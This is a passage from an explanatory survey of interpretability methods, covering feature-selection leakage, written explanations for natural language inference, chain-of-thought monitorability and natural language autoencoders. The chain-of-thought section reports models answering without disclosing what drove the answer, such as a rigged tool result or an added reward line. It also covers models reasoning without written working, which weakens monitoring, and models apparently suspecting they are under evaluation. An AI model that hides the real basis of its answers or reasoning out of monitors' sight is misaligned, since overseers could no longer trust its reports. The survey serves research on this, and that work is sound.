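$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose two features have noisy scores of −0.5 and −1.0. At $\tau = 1$ their weights are 0.62 and 0.38, but at $\tau = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used, they are 0.993 and 0.007. The weights at $\tau = 0.1$ almost select the first feature and reject the second, but they still have a gradient that training can use.

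### One pixel is enough

This design is attractive because the predictor never receives the unselected input, so that input supposedly cannot contribute to the prediction. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this property "certification of exclusion".

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel of each image. It got 96.0% of them right, although no single pixel's value contains enough information to identify a digit. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and picked a pixel whose position stood for it, and the predictor had learned to infer the digit from that position. This problem is called encoding, and it is similar to the leakage in concept scores.

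Their first lemma shows that joint training rewards this behaviour. In images with only ten pixels, a selector can leave everything blank for a 0, select the first pixel for a 1, the second for a 2, and so on up to 9. The predictor can then get every digit right from the selection alone, ignoring the pixel's brightness. If the digits are equally common, the average penalty is $0.9\lambda$, compared with $5\lambda$ for a selector that shows five informative pixels and achieves the same accuracy. The code therefore scores better under the joint objective. The lemma states that if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under that objective selects at most one feature.

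A further lemma covers uncertain answers, which are common in real data. The digit images have 784 pixels, which allow 307,721 masks with two pixels or fewer. A selector could use the choice of mask to encode a set of probabilities, such as 70% for a 4 and 30% for a 9.

These lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training does not always reach. INVASE, for example, learned to select much the same pixels for every digit.

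### Features that decide which other features matter

The second problem is easier to miss because the selected features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. The level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which images to check next. If it is abnormal, images of the heart are the most useful for predicting the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

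A selector can read the troponin value and then show the predictor either the heart images or the X-ray. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives. Showing troponin too would add to the penalty without improving the prediction, so the best solution leaves it out. A doctor would see a sensible explanation that leaves out a value every prediction depends on. The second lemma proves that this omission occurs for any decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features.

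In artificial data with one such feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although it mattered in all of them.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove in *Hide&Seek* that the branches don't need different features. Suppose a stall sells ice cream only on days of at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means warm. If 60% of days are warm, the pair can leave out the only relevant feature 60% of the time without losing accuracy. In their tests, with two equally likely cases, INVASE found the deciding feature about 51% of the time. That feature accounted for nearly all the relevant features INVASE missed, and adding it back by hand raised the share found from between 83% and 90% to almost 100%.

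### Training on random masks

A code works only if the predictor has learned it. Jethani and colleagues therefore built EVAL-X, an independent evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible regardless of the input, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the answer. If training succeeds fully, EVAL-X gives the true probability of each answer for any set of visible features. Researchers can test a selector by giving its selections to EVAL-X and checking whether the predictions are still accurate.

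REAL-X uses the same idea to build the network itself. Its predictor trains on random masks, and its selector learns to find small parts of the input from which the predictor performs well. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector, the two cannot develop a code in which the choice of inputs itself signals the answer. BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains the two jointly, served as a control.

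| Design | Digits right with its own predictor | Digits right with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence that joint training causes the encoding, since little else differs between them. REAL-X also selected the deciding feature every time in the artificial data. But it was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network, which got 97.8% of the digits right, and up to 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

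Training with random masks also requires one network to predict from many different subsets of features. With eleven features there are 2,048 possible subsets, and EVAL-X scored only slightly below 2,048 separately trained models, one per subset. With 784 pixels, nearly every random mask shows between 330 and 450 of them, so EVAL-X had practically never been trained on a single-pixel image before it was used to evaluate L2X. Its assessment of L2X was surely right, but the 11.4% is a rough estimate of what one pixel reveals.

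### Evidence chosen to suit the answer

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the designs that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) conclude in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that it leaks. They disagree because the two teams define a leak differently. In a small example, two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network has to predict their sum. The third column shows a code from Oosterhuis and colleagues, and the last shows what a selector could do with a predictor trained on random masks.

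| Inputs | Sum | Shown under joint training | Shown to a random-mask predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | First input | Both |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Second input | Nothing |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Second input | Nothing |
| 0, 0 | 0 | Nothing | Both |

The jointly trained pair gets every sum right while showing 0.75 inputs on average, because each row looks different to the predictor. The random-mask predictor has learned no code, and when it receives nothing, it predicts the average, which is 1. But the selector has access to both inputs and shows nothing exactly when the sum is 1. The predictions are again perfect, with one input shown on average, although the sum can't be determined from the shown values alone unless both are shown.

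So a selector can mislead without a code, much as a lawyer can by presenting only the evidence that favours a client. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it shows. In the table, the decision to show nothing depends on both hidden inputs.

They tested this on a problem small enough that they could calculate the lowest error any leak-free design could reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a related network for tabular data) all had errors below that limit, which is possible only with leakage.

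EVAL-X has the same weakness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a scheme that takes a model's verdict on a film review and picks words that tend to go with that verdict. If a review praises the acting and complains about the plot, the scheme might pick "great" for a positive verdict and "dull" for a negative one. It uses no information about how the model reached its verdict, yet its selections of 10 to 100 words passed the EVAL-X test.

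*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers such cases. Suppose 80% of reviews containing "great" are positive, but the share rises to 95% among reviews where the selector shows "great". The extra 15 percentage points come from the selector's choice to show the word, not from the word itself. The paper proves that EVAL-X and two other scores do not reliably rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones, and it proposes a score, STRIPE-X, that does.

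### Separate training and step-by-step selection

FRESH, a design for text by Jain and co-authors (2020), completely separates word selection from prediction. One network trains on full texts, and a post-hoc method scores how much each word mattered to that network's predictions. A second network trains on only the highest-scoring words and makes the final prediction from them alone. Because the second network sends no feedback to the selection step, the two cannot learn a shared code.

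But the scores may not accurately describe the first network, and the selection is not adjusted to suit the second. Because the first network has read the whole text, its choice of words can still depend on the answer, and the second network can learn any regularity in those choices. According to Puli and colleagues, a FRESH-based score is among those that cannot reliably distinguish explanations that encode the answer in this way from those that do not.

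Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid the problem by never letting the selector read ahead. Their method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden and repeats two steps:

1. It decides from the visible values alone whether to stop and predict.
2. If it continues, it reveals another feature, again choosing from the visible values alone. It can't hide a feature again.

In the sum example, SUWR has to reveal both inputs to be sure of the answer. If the task were to multiply them, it could stop whenever the first was 0. A chest-pain version would have to reveal troponin before using the result to choose between the heart images and the X-ray, so troponin would appear in the explanation. The team proves that SUWR has no leakage of any kind. In the team's tests on artificial data, SUWR always revealed the deciding feature.

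SUWR has to choose its first feature by the same rule for every input, because no part of the input has been revealed yet. This suits a doctor ordering tests but is awkward for photographs, where the object could be anywhere. Each step also requires another run of the selector, so on pictures of clothes, SUWR revealed pixels in patches of nine.

### Spurious features in clean data

Work from 2025 suggests that a selector and predictor can start encoding by accident. Liu and colleagues show a positive review of a beer's appearance from which the selector picked only a full stop. They call the example cherry-picked, but it illustrates a feedback loop. Although full stops have nothing to do with how a beer looks, an untrained selector may happen to pick them slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor then starts to associate them with a positive rating, so the selector gets better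 results by picking them from positive reviews, which strengthens the association. Cleaning the data would not help, because the data never contained this link.

To test how readily predictors learn from meaningless words, the team trained one on a random tenth of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real information. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which means it had largely memorised the fragments. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor can reward a selector for useless choices, but not that a selector created a false link.

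Their repair adds an attacker, a third network that searches each review for words that push the predictor to the wrong answer. If full stops have come to mean "positive", the attacker can pick them from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 answer on whatever the attacker finds. Afterwards, attacks succeeded about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. The selections also became more plausible. When the selector could pick about 10% of the words, its overlap with the words people had marked as evidence about appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on a 100-point scale. However, the method doesn't guarantee that all encoding is removed.

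Hide&Seek, the 2026 design by Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but removes the blanks. It replaces hidden features with values drawn at random from the data, so the predictor can't easily tell which ones are real. (Senetaire and colleagues had already argued for filling gaps with several plausible values.) To make training smooth, it mixes real and random values:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j$$

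Here $x_j$ is the real value, $\hat{x}_j$ the random one and $m_j$ a number between 0 and 1. In the artificial tests, Hide&Seek typically found the deciding feature every time. It took five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

The team argues that leakage would be impossible with strict yes-or-no masks and replacement values that fit the visible ones. The working version has neither, and it counts a feature as selected only when $m_j$ is above 0.5. A feature at 0.3 is therefore left out of the explanation even though 30% of its value reaches the predictor. Even if both conditions were met, a selector that sees every feature could keep only the values that favour one answer. Strongly correlated features were also a problem. With real credit card records and artificial labels, between 28% and 39% of the selected features were irrelevant in the three tasks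 that had a deciding feature.

### Knowing which evidence and knowing how

SUWR correctly classified a picture of trousers after revealing only two small patches. Its proof guarantees that the rest of the picture had no influence, but doesn't explain why those patches indicate trousers. The network might have detected the gap between the legs, or a brightness that happens to be common in this dataset's pictures of trousers. SUWR also reports its prediction after every patch, so a user can see which patch changed the answer, but an ordinary opaque network still computes each prediction from the pixels.

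In the beer review, the predictor may have responded to "very pleasant" or to "ruby red-amber". The highlighted phrase contains both, so the explanation doesn't show which one the predictor used. A user can test this by deleting one part and running the predictor again.

With an additive predictor, a user could read off what each selected feature contributed. The selector would still be opaque, so a doctor could not see why it had selected a pneumonia patient's asthma but not their age.

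## Can a network explain its prediction in words?

A selector can show that a beer rating came from a phrase about a ruby red colour, but not how the predictor interpreted the phrase. A written explanation could add that step, for example by saying that the reviewer liked the colour. It could also include background knowledge that isn't in the input. But a network can learn to write good reasons for its predictions without using those reasons to make them.

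### Explanations to learn from

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) contains about 570,000 human-written explanations for natural language inference. In this task, a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, if the premise describes doctors operating on a patient and the hypothesis describes them operating on a man, the right label is neutral, and the dataset's explanation is "Not every patient is a man."

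The 6,325 crowd workers first highlighted the words they considered decisive, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them. The team had workers redo the 11% of explanations that just copied both input sentences into a template. In a sample of 1,000, the final error rate was 9.6%. The rate was twice as high for entailment, partly because workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

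These explanations are harder to guess than labels. In this dataset, words like "nobody" or "sleeping" in the hypothesis usually mean that the label is contradiction, so a network can often guess the label without the premise. Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, one network got 66 labels right, while another, trained to write explanations, scored about 7 out of 100 for its explanations. A network that does much better than this at explanations must be using the premise somewhere. But if one part of the network writes the explanation and another picks the label, the part that picks the label may still be relying on individual words in the hypothesis.

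### Predicting first or explaining first

The team built both possible orders. In predict-then-explain, an encoder turns the two sentences into a list of features $f$. A classifier $c$ picks the label $\hat{y}$, and a generator $g$ then writes the explanation $e$ from the features and the label:

$$\hat{y} = c(f), \qquad e = g(f, \hat{y})$$

All the parts train together on a weighted sum of the two errors:

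$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

In explain-then-predict, the generator writes first, and a separately trained classifier $h$ picks the label from the explanation alone:

$$e = g(f), \qquad \hat{y} = h(e)$$

| Design | Labels right | Explanations right |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 84.0% | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
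| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The researchers graded the explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The last column covers only the pairs among the first 100 that the network labeled correctly, about 80 for predict-then-explain. Each figure could easily be off by several points.

These designs also differ in more than order. The team chose the settings of the predict-then-explain network for label accuracy, and the settings of the other two for how well they predicted human explanations. Attention, which let the generator look back at individual words in both sentences, raised the score by another 14 points with the order unchanged.

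The explanations had to be graded by hand because automatic scoring failed. BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts the word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. The predict-then-explain network scored 22.4, and a third human explanation scored 22.5 against the other two, yet only about a third of the network's explanations were right. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using the dataset therefore check just 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Camburu's *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations* describes a procedure for networks that answer questions about pictures, in which human graders decide whether each explanation justifies the answer.

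Such grades measure whether an explanation is a correct argument for the answer. In her thesis, Camburu distinguishes this from whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose a predict-then-explain network receives a premise about a man riding a bicycle and a hypothesis about a man sleeping. Its classifier might answer "contradiction" only because it has learned to react to "sleeping". The generator then receives this label and the features of both sentences, and writes that nobody can sleep and ride a bicycle at once. A grader would give this explanation full marks, although it does not describe how the classifier chose the label.

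Because the generator has no access to the classifier's inner workings, as Camburu points out, it couldn't describe the classifier's shortcut even if training rewarded it for doing so. Replacing the classifier with one that gave the same label for a different reason wouldn't change the explanation.

### A label that depends only on the explanation

Explain-then-predict removes this gap because the final classifier receives only the explanation. Anything that affects the label has to pass through the text, as it would through a concept bottleneck. Camburu expects this to make faithful explanations more likely, but it lowers label accuracy by about two percentage points.

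The text may still affect the label through something other than its argument. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why a woman in the park implies a person in the park and why it contradicts the claim that nobody is there. A classifier that receives only this sentence can't tell which label it supports. The design works because people usually phrase their explanations in ways that reveal the label, and the classifier got 96.8% of labels right from the explanations alone.

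The wording of human explanations can reveal the label. Annotators often wrote "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs and "X implies Y" for entailment. A classifier could learn to predict the label from these templates and ignore X and Y. The generator, which receives both sentences, could then pick a label by any shortcut and signal it through the choice of template. This is the encoding problem from the previous section, except that the two parts don't have to develop a code, because the human explanations already contain one.

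The results fit this suspicion. Even the best explain-then-predict network earned less than two-thirds of the marks for its explanations on pairs it labelled correctly, so the right label often followed from a wrong or incomplete argument. Camburu and colleagues conclude that when a network explains first, there is more reason to trust that its correct labels rest on correct arguments. The comparison between the two designs is fair, but a correct label was still weak evidence of a correct argument.

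Explanations can also be useful as training data, regardless of what they reveal about a prediction. Camburu reused the encoder from the predict-then-explain network on ten other language tasks. Compared with an encoder trained without explanations, it did significantly better on four tasks and worse on one. When the extra module learned to reproduce the input sentences instead, the encoder did worse on six tasks and better on two. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the explanations and not just from generating text.

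### Leading a network to contradict itself

If a network's explanations contradict each other, something must be wrong, even if nobody knows how the network works. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) introduced an automatic search for such contradictions and applied it to the explain-then-predict network with attention.

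The search keeps the premise fixed and looks for a new hypothesis that will produce a contradictory explanation:

1. It records the network's explanation for an ordinary pair of sentences.
2. It writes statements that contradict this explanation, either by deleting "not" or by moving the content into the formula for another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
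3. A second network, trained to work backwards from a premise and an explanation, proposes a hypothesis that might lead to the contradictory statement.
4. The original network receives the new hypothesis, and the search counts a success only if its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the network predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis that he is outside, it predicted "contradiction" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

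The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. Some of the new hypotheses were nonsense, such as a child "riding a helmet". In a hand-checked sample of 100, 82 were realistic, so the team estimates that about 443 distinct contradictions came from realistic sentences, equal to 4.5% of the number of test pairs. The search used only a few simple rules and required exact matches, so it probably missed many others. The team also looked for contradictions by hand three times and found none, so a few consistent explanations are weak evidence that the network is consistent overall.

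If a network's explanations contradict each other, its decision process is faulty, at least one explanation is unfaithful, or both. Camburu and colleagues imagine a network that answers two questions about the same photograph. Its answer to "Is there an animal?" is "Yes, because there is a dog," but its answer to "Is there a husky?" is "No, because there is no dog." If both explanations are faithful, the network detected the dog for one question and missed it for the other, so its decision process is faulty. If it detected the dog both times and rejected the husky because of the breed, its decisions were sound and the second explanation is unfaithful.

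In the snowboarding case, the architecture gave the final classifier only the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside", so that false sentence did lead to the wrong label. It is unclear whether the classifier used the sentence's meaning or only the word "not".

A network could pass this test and still give unfaithful explanations. The bicycle network could explain every contradiction sensibly and consistently while its classifier still responded to the word "sleeping".

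### Reasoning written before an answer

Current language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles explain-then-predict, because the model computes each new word from all the words before it, including its own reasoning. If it writes that 17 × 24 is 340 + 68, it can use those numbers when it produces 408.

Unlike the final classifier in e-SNLI, however, a language model still has the question in front of it. If $x$ is the question and $e$ the written reasoning, the two designs compute

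$$\hat{y} = h(e) \quad \text{(explain-then-predict)}, \qquad \hat{y} = h(x, e) \quad \text{(language model)}$$

The answer can therefore depend on the reasoning, on the question directly, or on both. Even if a model uses every line of its reasoning, each line gives the result of a computation inside the network but doesn't show the computation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case in which a model's answer apparently bypassed the tool it had called. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Anyone who saw it call the tool and then answer would assume that the answer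 came from the tool. An analysis of the model's internal features indicated that it had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's.

Another of their examples doesn't require looking inside the model. When they asked for a random odd number, the model always gave one. When they added a line to its instructions stating that even numbers earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number. Nothing else was different, so the added line must have caused the change, but the model never mentioned the reward. They note that this behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt.

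### How much of the reasoning is visible?

Written reasoning is still useful despite such cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) tested how well an observer can work out what a model is doing, and found that reading the reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting than looking only at the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to understand. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to follow, although it needed more computation.

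OpenAI describes most of the models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitorability depends on how informative the text is, and informative text is not necessarily faithful.

More recent studies have asked how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI study, found that this ability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text during its initial training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, so the ability to reason without writing tends to grow as models improve.

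draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for this link and reports a strong correlation. A correlation across models can't fully separate perplexity from other changes between generations, such as new architectures, which Wang and colleagues found can also help. One example is a looped transformer, which runs each word through the same layers several times. This gives the model more computation for each word that it writes. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, reportedly works this way.

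The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested that model on mathematics problems without letting it write down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, it solved problems that would take a student good at competition mathematics about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

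If a model needs its written reasoning to solve a problem, then at least part of the solution must pass through the text. If it can solve the problem without writing any reasoning, the text might contain the real working, or it might be a derivation of an answer the model already had. The AISI result moves many more problems into this uncertain category. It does not show that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning has no effect on its answers, and testing that would require a different experiment.

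Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over the content of its reasoning. The 2025 study had found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. Both findings can be true, because a model that can control its reasoning may not do so, and Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. They still expect written reasoning to become less revealing as models grow more capable. AISI has found the same trend in its own tests. In its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

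Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning carries a lot of information about its output. They use mutual information, which also appears in the leakage measures for concept bottlenecks. The method improved monitorability in three models that had earlier been deliberately trained to give less informative reasoning. In ordinary models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and more consistent with it.

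Relevance and consistency are necessary for a faithful explanation but do not guarantee one. If a model invented an argument for "yes" before every "yes" and one for "no" before every "no", its reasoning would fully predict its answers. The reward therefore makes it easier to predict what a model will do from its reasoning, but an observer still needs other evidence to know why the model does it.

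### Putting an internal state into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that evidence inside the model. When a language model processes a word, each layer represents the word, along with information about the preceding text, as a long list of numbers called an activation. People can't read these numbers directly, so the team trained a second language model to translate an activation into a few paragraphs of English.

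Nobody has a correct translation to train on, so the team needed another way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. It added a third model that receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers. The describing model is called the verbalizer and the rebuilding model the reconstructor. Together they form a natural language autoencoder. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt list, training minimises the average of

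$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, like the selector that Lei and colleagues trained on beer reviews, and is rewarded for closer reconstructions.

The score for a finished pair is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

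Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing $\bar{h}$ leaves an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model they describe. Training on text summaries first brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and joint training then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

The descriptions helped the team work out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka, the first obvious hint. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This made them suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

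### What successful rebuilding proves

The reconstructor receives only the description, so a high score shows that the description carries a good deal of information about the activation, but that information may not lie in what the words mean to a person. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. Training had evidently produced a code shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor, as it can with a selector and predictor.

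The final version used the summaries and a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to ordinary language. The team then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes should break any code that depends on exact wording, but the scores fell only slightly. This is good evidence that most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

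Individual statements can still be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated a false statement that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so readers can't use the reconstruction score to tell which statements are false. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

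These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can look up. The more interesting claims are about the model itself, such as that it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled descriptions from 16 sets of evaluation tasks. In ten of them, more than 5% of the transcripts had at least one description that referred to an evaluation, and in seven of those ten, the model's own text never did. The figure for ordinary coding conversations was 4%. When the team rewrote the evaluation tasks to look more realistic, the percentage generally fell, as expected if the descriptions reflect something real. The team uses these percentages only to compare tasks, not to measure how strongly the model suspects anything.

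Finally, an activation may contain information that the model never uses. To test this, the team edited a description and measured the effect on the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model stopped ending its line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

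That edit contained the word "mouse", which might have been enough to make the model more likely to write it. A better test used the request for an odd number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the line about even numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not name the desired answer, so the result suggests that the description had captured something the model was using to choose a number. But this result applies only to that activation in that task, and a new description would need its own test.

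A natural language autoencoder gives post-hoc explanations. Its verbalizer and reconstructor begin as copies of the model they describe and train together, but the model's own weights stay fixed, so deleting the verbalizer and reconstructor would not change its answers. A false description can therefore mislead readers without affecting the model's predictions. In an explain-then-predict network, a false sentence can also cause a wrong label, as it did for the snowboarder.

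## When is an explanation part of the decision?

An explain-then-predict network can't make a prediction without its explanation, while a natural language autoencoder is purely post-hoc. Many designs are harder to classify. The best known is the self-explaining neural network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). It both restricts the form of the computation and has parts that produce an explanation of each prediction.

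### From linear regression to a self-explaining network

Linear regression predicts with

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

People can read this formula because every $x_i$ is something they have measured, every coefficient $\theta_i$ shows how strongly and in which direction that input changes the prediction, and the contributions add up. But each coefficient is the same for everyone, so the formula cannot express that a high temperature might matter more for an old patient than for a young one.

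Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore let a neural network choose the coefficients afresh for each input. For images, they also replaced the raw pixels with a few concepts, whose scores come from another network. Leaving out the constant, this gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

The concept encoder $h$ produces the scores, a second network produces the weights $\theta$, and an aggregator combines them. The aggregator must keep the contributions separate and never lower the output when a contribution rises, but it doesn't have to be a sum. The explanation is the full list of scores and weights.

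Suppose the scores are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the weights are (2, −1, 0.5). The output is

$$2 \times 0.9 - 1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.85$$

and a reader learns that the second concept counted against the prediction. Weights of about (2.06, 0, 0) give the same output, but now only the first concept seems to matter. Infinitely many other weights would also give 1.85, and accuracy gives training no reason to prefer any of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without a further constraint, such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

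Their constraint is a penalty on

$$\big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^T J_h(x) \big\rVert$$

where $J_h$ contains the slope of every concept score with respect to every input. The first term is the output's actual response to small changes in the input. The second is the response it would have if the weights stayed fixed. When the aggregator is a sum, the difference is $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x)$, the part of the response that comes from shifting weights.

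In the example, a small change to the image might raise only the second score, from 0.2 to 0.3. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) imply that the output will fall to 1.75, while (2.06, 0, 0) imply no change. If the output does fall to 1.75, the training penalty penalizes the second set of weights. The penalty is a soft constraint, so the weights only approximate the true slopes.

### Accuracy, stability and readability

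The network classified 99.11% of handwritten digits correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty the team tried. On COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores that a company's algorithm gave to criminal defendants, its accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. The labels are the algorithm's scores, so these figures measure how well the models imitate the algorithm, not how well they predict crime.

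To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched around each input for the nearby input that changed the explanation most, relative to the change in the concepts (or in the raw input, for post-hoc methods). Their network was consistently and substantially more stable than LIME and the other post-hoc methods. They searched with gradients for their own network but allowed only 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the other methods. The weaker search probably favoured the post-hoc methods, because it was more likely to miss their largest instabilities. However, only the self-explaining network was trained to be stable. Stability also differs from faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should change if the model treats two similar patients very differently.

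Nobody tested whether people understood the explanations. The encoder learns the concepts without labels, partly by having to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, so the concepts have no names. A reader sees the training images that score highest on each concept and has to guess what they share. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola inspected these images themselves and judged, for example, that one concept stood for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

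### What the stability penalty leaves open

The penalty keeps the weights steady relative to the concepts, but not the concepts themselves. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this by altering a picture of a 9 so that its concept scores resembled those of a 2, though it still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one. Across the test set, altered pictures were typically closer in concept scores to a picture of another digit than unaltered pictures were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

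Zheng and colleagues also attacked an older prototype network whose weights are constants, so it satisfies the stability condition perfectly. After the attack, the stored digit most similar to a 2 was a 0, but the network still predicted a 2.

In the self-explaining network, the weights barely changed during the attack, which surprised the team. The network computes the weights from the pixels, not from the concept scores, so the weights can carry information about the image that the concept scores have lost. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola relied on the weights for most of the network's power. For colour photographs, they used five convolutional layers for the weights and two for the concepts.

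In the extreme case, every concept score would be 1 for every image, and the formula would reduce to a sum of weights from an ordinary opaque network. The stability penalty discourages this, since constant concepts can't account for any change in the output, but it doesn't rule out milder versions.

Later work had to change the design to use it on larger images. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) report in *C-SENN* that the original could not run on their dashboard photographs, from which a network decides whether a car can go forward, stop or turn. Their version adds training terms that make the concepts distinct. Its average F1 score was 0.618, compared with 0.610 for a concept bottleneck trained on 21 human-labelled concepts and 0.367 for a network without concepts.

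The learned concepts correlated only weakly with the human labels, though. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such concepts could lead to new insights. But the concepts could also be hard for a driver to interpret, and the only evidence on whether they are comes from looking at heat maps.

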